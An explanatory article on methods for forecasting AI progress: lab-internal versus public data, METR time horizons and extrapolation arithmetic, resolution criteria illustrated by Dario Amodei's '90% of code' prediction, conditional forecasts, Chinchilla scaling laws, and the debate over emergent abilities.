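# Forecasting AI progress from lab-internal and public data: methods, track record and limits

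## What is forecast, by whom and from what data

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date and what effects that will have. Most forecasts now concern large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Developers then train these models further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as "agents". The most capable models come from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which people in the field call labs.

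The most modest forecasts concern scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives the code and a bug report from a real software project, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, which means it no longer separates the best systems from one another and leaves little to forecast.

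Other forecasters estimate when AI will reach a broader milestone. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project, a small group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario, in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI far beyond human ability follows by early 2028.

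That scenario depends heavily on the pace of AI research, which people now forecast separately. Progress may compound if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help.

AI's effects on work and society are harder to predict from the technology alone, because they also depend on how quickly people adopt it. So far the public figures are mixed. US productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to Quartz's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at 0.01 percentage points. Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number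 of older developers kept growing.

### Who makes the forecasts

The labs make forecasts themselves, often in speeches and essays. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would exist in 2026 or 2027. The Ukrainian news site bin.ua (2025) compared his remark with a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The experts gave a rapid breakthrough a 23% chance. Even so, they expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030.

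Independent evaluators supply much of the evidence that forecasters argue over. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff in April 2026. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes its funding as mainly philanthropic; it accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money. Epoch AI, a research group, works more from public records and combines the results of many benchmarks into a capabilities index, which gives each model a single score.

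In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which is led by co-founder Jack Clark and combines three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic said the Institute was also developing an effort to forecast AI progress, and would report candidly using information that only the builders of frontier systems have.

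A research agenda followed in May, in which Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed and more frequent figures from the Anthropic Economic Index, its published data on how people use its model Claude, and fuller information about how much AI tools had sped up the company's own work. Much of this is groundwork for forecasting. One of the agenda's open questions is how to measure the total speed of AI research and development, and whether such a measure could give early warning of recursive self-improvement.

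### Public data and lab-internal data

Public data include research papers, test scores for released models, and official statistics on employment and output. Their great advantage is that other people can check them. An outside evaluator can also run the same tests on models from different companies, a comparison that no lab's private records allow.

Public measurements do not cover every frontier model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, it had no figures for three recent releases, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A lab may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

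Lab-internal data are evidence that only a developer holds, such as scores of unreleased models, training records, code statistics and staff surveys. Anthropic published some of its own in *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI.

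Unreleased models can change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading doesn't hold once the internal models are included. The estimated rate of improvement since October 2025 is then about 1.9 times the earlier rate, up from about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added.

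A lab can see its own unreleased models but mostly not those of its competitors, and its figures may not apply to other labs' models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published figures the company had long tracked privately on how well its models predict unseen text, measured before the later stages of training. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. But OpenAI used a test set from its own codebase, and it concedes that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This gave outsiders a second trend to study, but they still can't tell which company is ahead by comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

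The lab also decides what to publish, and sceptics suspect that this favours dramatic claims. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted by Scientific American on Anthropic's essay, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The suspicion is reasonable, since these companies raise money on expectations of progress, but they can also understate progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal records in autumn 2026 and judged that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

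### Measurement, extrapolation, attribution and forecast

In March 2025 METR published a chart of the length of tasks that AI could complete, with a trend line extended into the future. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the study provided little evidence about whether AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. It replies to the many readers who took the chart as confirmation that it would.

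Confusions like this come from mixing up four kinds of claim. A measurement is a claim about how existing systems did on some test. An extrapolation extends the pattern in those results, assuming it continues. A causal attribution is an explanation of the pattern. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, all things considered, including the ways the pattern might fail to hold. The same trend in task length can illustrate all four.

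METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the time horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

These estimates come from a limited set of tasks, so METR publishes each with a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling its tasks and test runs many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider, at 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Opus 4.6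 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little information about its upper limit.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks and runs METR used, not for the possibility that the tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work. Most of the tasks are software problems that a computer can score.

Extrapolation requires a growth rate. If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, a convenient measure of that rate is the doubling time, the period over which the quantity doubles. A rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours is eightfold, or three doublings. Over 12 months, that is one doubling every four months, which matches the recent rate that Anthropic cites. A quantity that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. The table extends the 12-hour figure by one year and varies the two inputs.

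| Starting value | Doubling time | Value after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 months | 96 hours |
| 12 hours | 7 months (the earlier trend) | about 39 hours |
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | 4 months | 40 hours |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | 4 months | 528 hours |

In eight-hour working days, the answers run from about five days to 66. Anthropic's forecast that AI could handle tasks of several weeks in 2027 is conditional on "if this trend holds", and the arithmetic is not evidence that it will. The estimated doubling time also changes with the tasks used to measure it. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161, though the models behind the two figures were mostly the same. The result is also hard to check, because METR regards measurements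 above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Anthropic argues that the doubling time shortened from seven months to four because AI is already accelerating the development of AI. The trend line alone cannot establish this cause, since extra computing power or a run of good human ideas could also have shortened the doubling time. Anthropic therefore cites its internal records as support.

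People who agree on the data points in OpenAI's series on text prediction still disagree about their cause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the measure had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI credits most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, likewise suggests that two years of ordinary human research arrived at once, after a period in which the company had failed to scale up pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord wonders whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR concluded that AI accounted for most of the speed-up,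 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The cause affects what to expect next, because a backlog of human research runs out, whereas help from AI might grow as the AI improves.

Anthropic considers several ways in which the trend could stall, such as diminishing returns to scale or a shortage of chips and electricity, and judges a stall unlikely. It thinks it more likely that AI will do most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction. This forecast is stated in words, so two readers could easily attach different odds to "likely".

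Forecasters who want to be more exact give a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible outcomes. For example, Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median date was therefore 2052, which means she thought arrival by then about as likely as not. She was not predicting arrival in that particular year, and she put 40% on the period between 2031 and 2052. About 20% is left for dates after 2100 and the possibility that it never arrives. An average has no meaning when some outcomes have no date, which is one reason to quote a median here.

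Reporting only the median can also hide a large disagreement. Two forecasters might both give a median of 2052, while one puts the chance of arrival by 2031 at 2% and the other at 20%. For someone deciding whether to prepare now, that difference matters much more than the shared median.

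## Turning a question about future AI into one that can be settled

Two people who give the same median date may be forecasting different events. People in the field usually call these dates "timelines". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several events that the word is used for, including an AI system gaining a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Which event a forecaster means matters a good deal, because an ability might exist for years before it has much effect.

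Before people can compare forecasts or check them later, they have to agree on how to settle the question. Forecasters call the rules for settling it resolution criteria. These criteria specify a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge, along with any conditions on which the forecast depends.

A forecaster could turn "When will AI replace programmers?" into a question that can be settled, such as "Will US employment of software developers in December 2028 be at least 30% below its December 2025 level, according to official statistics?" They could also add the condition that total employment has not fallen, so that a recession doesn't decide the answer.

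This question has a clear answer, but it isn't quite the original question. Employers might keep programmers who write no code, or lay programmers off for reasons unrelated to AI. Most questions about AI involve a similar compromise between what people want to know and what someone can check.

### Milestones in use

The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that can do almost everything. People define it so differently that in a 2023 survey the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term and defines narrower milestones instead. One of them relies on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

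| Milestone | Test | Obstacle to checking it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Roughly, AI can do almost everything | People disagree about the definition |
| Automated Coder | Using 5% of a lab's computing power, AI alone is as productive at coding as the lab's human coders would be without AI | Labs use people and AI together |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI passes the Automated Coder test and, using 1% of the computing power, matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher | No lab has such a staff |
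| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | With three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, AI could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs | Employers may be slow to adopt it |

All three of the narrower tests involve hypothetically placing a future system in the present day, so that later changes in labs and jobs don't alter the standard it must meet. But present-day labs will have changed by the time the system exists.

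The group's more recent descriptions are easier to understand, but they also depend on hypothetical choices. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly, as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

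In practice, a company can keep both its engineers and its AI, and it has reason to do so as long as the engineers add anything. An Automated Coder could therefore exist while labs were still hiring programmers, and layoffs would not prove that one existed. A lab could compare AI working alone with people working without AI on similar projects, but the trial would be expensive and would cover only a small part of the lab's work.

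Short summaries can also overstate a milestone. The AI Futures Project writes that a Superhuman AI Researcher makes "all human researchers obsolete", but AI could outperform an unaided human team and still do better with some human help. The November update describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, but the formal test only requires AI to be able to do 95% of remote jobs, and not all at the same time.

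Benchmark scores, staff numbers and the share of code that AI writes are easier to observe than a milestone itself. They are evidence about whether the milestone has arrived, but somebody still has to judge how much evidence is enough. A forecaster can deal with this by naming a panel of judges in advance.

Definitions also change over time. The original "AI 2027" forecast was for a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* describes as completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The Automated Coder, which replaced it as the headline milestone, has a weaker efficiency requirement. Part of the difference between the old and new dates therefore reflects the new definition rather than a change of opinion.

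### A worked example: 90% of the code

In March 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Dario Amodei how AI would affect jobs (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript). He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and thought "we'll be there in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added that within a year AI "may" be writing practically all code.

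The twelve-month statement can't be wrong, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. The 90% prediction has a threshold and a deadline, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant, how to count it, or who would judge the result. The prediction was bold on any reading, because even at Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

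In October 2025, a little over seven months after the prediction, the AI safety group Redwood Research published the most careful attempt to judge it, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood charitably assumed that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. It counted lines merged into a shared codebase, as long as employees did or might have done that kind of work. It left out code that AI produces during its own training, and probably also one-off scripts that were never merged.

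On that count, Redwood estimated AI's share at about 50% and concluded that the prediction had not come true. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If every useful script counted, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though this was hard to measure. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff because the company had not published a precise figure.

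Amodei, however, called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic in an interview that autumn. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers.

Anthropic's later figures explain some of the disagreement. Its figure of over 80% for May 2026 counts only lines merged to production, while its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by a person. The true share of merged lines may therefore have passed 90%.

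In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure covers that month's additions, not the whole codebase. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If it is a set of changes, a one-line fix counts as much as a thousand-line program, and the figure is not comparable with the one for May.

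In late 2025, the technology news site The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction for the world's code as a whole. Claude gave it an F, using estimates from industry surveys. The estimates are rough, but they are so far below 90% that more precise ones would be unlikely to change the grade.

| Whose code | Which code | Date | AI's share | 90% reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | All code | Late 2025 | About 40% | No |
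| Everyone's | Code in production | Late 2025 | 20–25% | No |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | October 2025 | About 50% | No |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines and useful scripts | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| Anthropic's | Lines merged to production | May 2026 | Over 80% | Unclear |
| Anthropic's | "Contributions" | September 2026 | Over 90% | Yes |

The only clear "yes" for a whole company came a year after the deadline. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true in 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. The May figure falls within that period but doesn't settle whether Redwood was right.

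Amodei's prediction looks more accurate if the group considered is small enough. By late January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). A lenient judge also makes the prediction look more accurate. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and had erred only by putting the matter too simply.

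Amodei's prediction, as he worded it, is most fairly judged as right about the direction but too early about the date. How much this should count against him depends on how confident he was. He gave no probability, but Redwood reads his words as implying about a 65% chance within six months. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss about a third of predictions made with that confidence, so this miss alone is weak evidence of poor judgement.

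Better wording would have settled the argument about the verdict, but the share of code written by AI would still be a poor measure of how much AI helps. METR (2026) notes that AI might speed up the writing of some low-stakes code more than twentyfold, but that this code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Amodei himself told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion". He distinguished it from AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, and from a 90% fall in demand for software engineers, which he expects to come later still. Redwood asked Anthropic to forecast more meaningful outcomes over the next 3 to 12 months, such as which kinds of software task AI will be able to do alone.

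### Forecasts with conditions

When a forecast depends on events that the forecaster is not trying to predict, it can be made conditional, stating what will happen if a given condition holds. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supporting material implied that they did, but some of the authors had assumed the opposite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then decided to forecast what would happen if development went "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this more informative than trying to account for how likely various slowdowns were.

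Making a forecast conditional on no slowdown separates a technical question from a political one, and readers can supply their own odds of a slowdown. But the same person's conditional and overall forecasts can sound quite different. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks there is a 75% chance of no slowdown. The overall chance of arrival is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. That person could honestly call arrival by then likely without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

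In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", while Mowshowitz put the chance at under 50%. His estimate had no such condition and he thinks a slowdown is possible, so part of the gap may reflect that possibility rather than different views of the technology.

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition fails. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. Suppose governments restrict AI development in 2027 and no Automated Coder arrives by that date. Nobody could then call the forecast right or wrong, because it concerned a world without the restrictions, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that world. If an Automated Coder did arrive by then despite the restrictions, that would at least count in the forecast's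 favour, because restrictions should only have delayed it.

AI developers could well slow down or pause. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, which would make their own forecast impossible to score.

A condition also needs resolution criteria. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" is probably never true, since even a lab in a hurry has a limited budget and spends some time on safety tests. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" doesn't define "substantial", so a forecaster whose date had passed could blame a three-month delay for security work. Anthropic's forecast of several-week tasks has a different weakness, because its condition, "if this trend holds", excludes the main way the forecast could be wrong.

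### Checklist for judging a question

- Is it clear whose work or which systems count, and how to measure them?
- What exact result, by what date, would make the answer "yes"?
- Could someone observe that result, or does it depend on a choice that no company will face?
- Who decides, and will that person have the necessary data? It should not be the forecaster.
- Did the forecaster give a probability, or only a word such as "may" or "likely"?
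- If there is a condition, could people agree on whether it held?
- Would a "yes" tell you what you originally wanted to know?

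## Predicting a model's performance and failures before release

Before training a large model, a developer can ask what it will score on a particular test. The question passes most of these checks because the test already exists, the answer arrives within months, and the developer will have the data. The forecast also saves money, because a lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Developers therefore train many small models first, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. Researchers have also begun to forecast how often a model will misbehave, with less success so far.

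### Scaling laws

Developers' most reliable predictions are of a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Developers average it over a large amount of text.

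A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to the scale of training. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
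- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size. The constant A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and b playing the same parts.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the second term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the third term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next token.

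Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a lab with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts loss from N and D, gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla a lower one. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

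The published constants were nevertheless wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. One reason was that DeepMind had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program averaged errors instead of adding them, and so stopped before it reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

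| | Published in 2022 | Refit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's total predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The published and refitted constants give predictions of Chinchilla's loss that differ by less than 2%, but they imply quite different ratios of training data to model size. With the published constants, limited data adds twice as much to the loss as limited model size, and the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, the two contributions are nearly equal and the best ratio is about 20, the ratio DeepMind chose using two other methods in the same paper. A formula can therefore predict total loss well and still give a poor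 split of compute between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow because the exponents a and b are almost equal.

Fitting old runs is also easier than predicting new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a somewhat different trend in their smallest models than in their larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula is fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicts the higher-compute runs less well, and the error grows with the gap in compute.

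### From loss to test scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both a model's loss and a measure more useful to people outside a lab. For the loss, OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L = aC^b + c, to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In this law, C is training compute and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase fell very close to the curve.

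The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer can mark. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI assumed that −log(pass rate), averaged over problems, would fall as a power law in compute. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so this fails for problems that small models never solve. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

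OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, which makes them more impressive than a curve drawn afterwards. But it registered them internally and never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation. The omitted problems were also the furthest beyond existing models' abilities, so a forecaster would most want to know about those.

A test called Hindsight Neglect shows that trends can mislead forecasters. The test measures whether a model can judge a bet by its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been scoring worse than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an even lower score.

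*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the score of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained small models with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. It fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Meta used the line to estimate the loss at the planned compute and the curve to convert that loss into a score. The prediction was only slightly too low, although the final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run.

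For the second step, Meta used its older Llama 2 models as well as the small models. The Llama 2 models had used more compute, so they provided data from further up the S-curve. An established lab can do this easily, but a new lab has no earlier large models to add.

Scores are harder to predict than loss, partly because the relationship between the two often follows an S-curve. The curve is steep in the middle, so a small error in predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Near the bottom it is almost flat, so small models that all score close to chance give little sign of when improvement will start.

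Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 40% probability. It is marked right if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 45%, even though its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the remaining 60% is divided, which can't be determined from the loss on the correct answer.

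*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) argues that the two-step method makes predictions less accurate because errors in the first step carry into the second. The paper instead predicts accuracy Q directly from compute C with −ln Q = A/C^α, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.2, for example, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 65%.

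Krajewski and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks, fitting the law to smaller runs and predicting runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. This is good evidence that scores are more predictable than many researchers had thought, but 6.7 times is a much smaller extrapolation than Meta's 3,800 times. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing when they fitted the law, so it can't help much with a task that no small model has begun to learn.

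A single curve may not suit every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some scores level off or fall as models grow, and uses a neural network trained on the records of many open models instead of a fixed curve. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-curve. Because the network needs results from early in a training run, it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

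### Sudden jumps in ability

If some abilities appear without warning, they can't be predicted by fitting curves to the results of small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, while models trained with more did sharply better.

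One of their cases shows how such a jump can mislead experts. When given no further examples, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of similar design, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and gets credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model's accuracy on each token improves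 steadily, but someone who sees only a few models' scores will see what looks like a sudden jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are marked. In GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump disappeared when the paper counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original strict marking. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of marking, both of which give full credit or none.

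Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there are no partly right answers for the scoring to miss. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing. With two options, a model's answer changes from wrong to right when its probability on the right one rises from 49% to 51%. When they scored another model family, LaMDA, by the probability it gave to the right option, its jumps disappeared too.

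The remaining disagreement is about prediction. Wei and colleagues also found that loss on six of the tasks improved while scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict where scores would rise sharply. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues shows that forecasters can get earlier warning by testing small models on many questions and giving partial credit. A model's usefulness may still jump, though, because many practical tasks are all or nothing. A program that is 95% correct, for example, may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, still treats abrupt improvements as hard to foresee from smaller models.

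### Predictions from public models

Part of the trouble is that one developer trains only a few models of a kind, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when it has only five points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by using models that other people had already trained. Raw compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different developers, because some use it much more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few underlying dimensions in the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks. A single general dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

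Within each family of models, the general dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, though the line's starting point and slope differed between families. Ruan and colleagues could then convert any model's abilities into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match them, a measure close to the effective compute used in timeline models.

Ruan and colleagues fitted S-curves relating these dimensions to scores on harder tasks, using only weaker models, then checked the curves on stronger ones. The curves predicted performance on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents. Ruan and colleagues publicly registered their formulas in May 2024, and by September they had 20 newer models to test them on. The predictions for the emergent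 tasks held up, including for a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

This is stronger evidence than a fit to old data, but Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, so GPT-4 had to exist already. Forecasting an untrained model requires first predicting its general ability from compute, using the relationship between the two for its particular model family. The test on agents was also small, with only one or two models held out.

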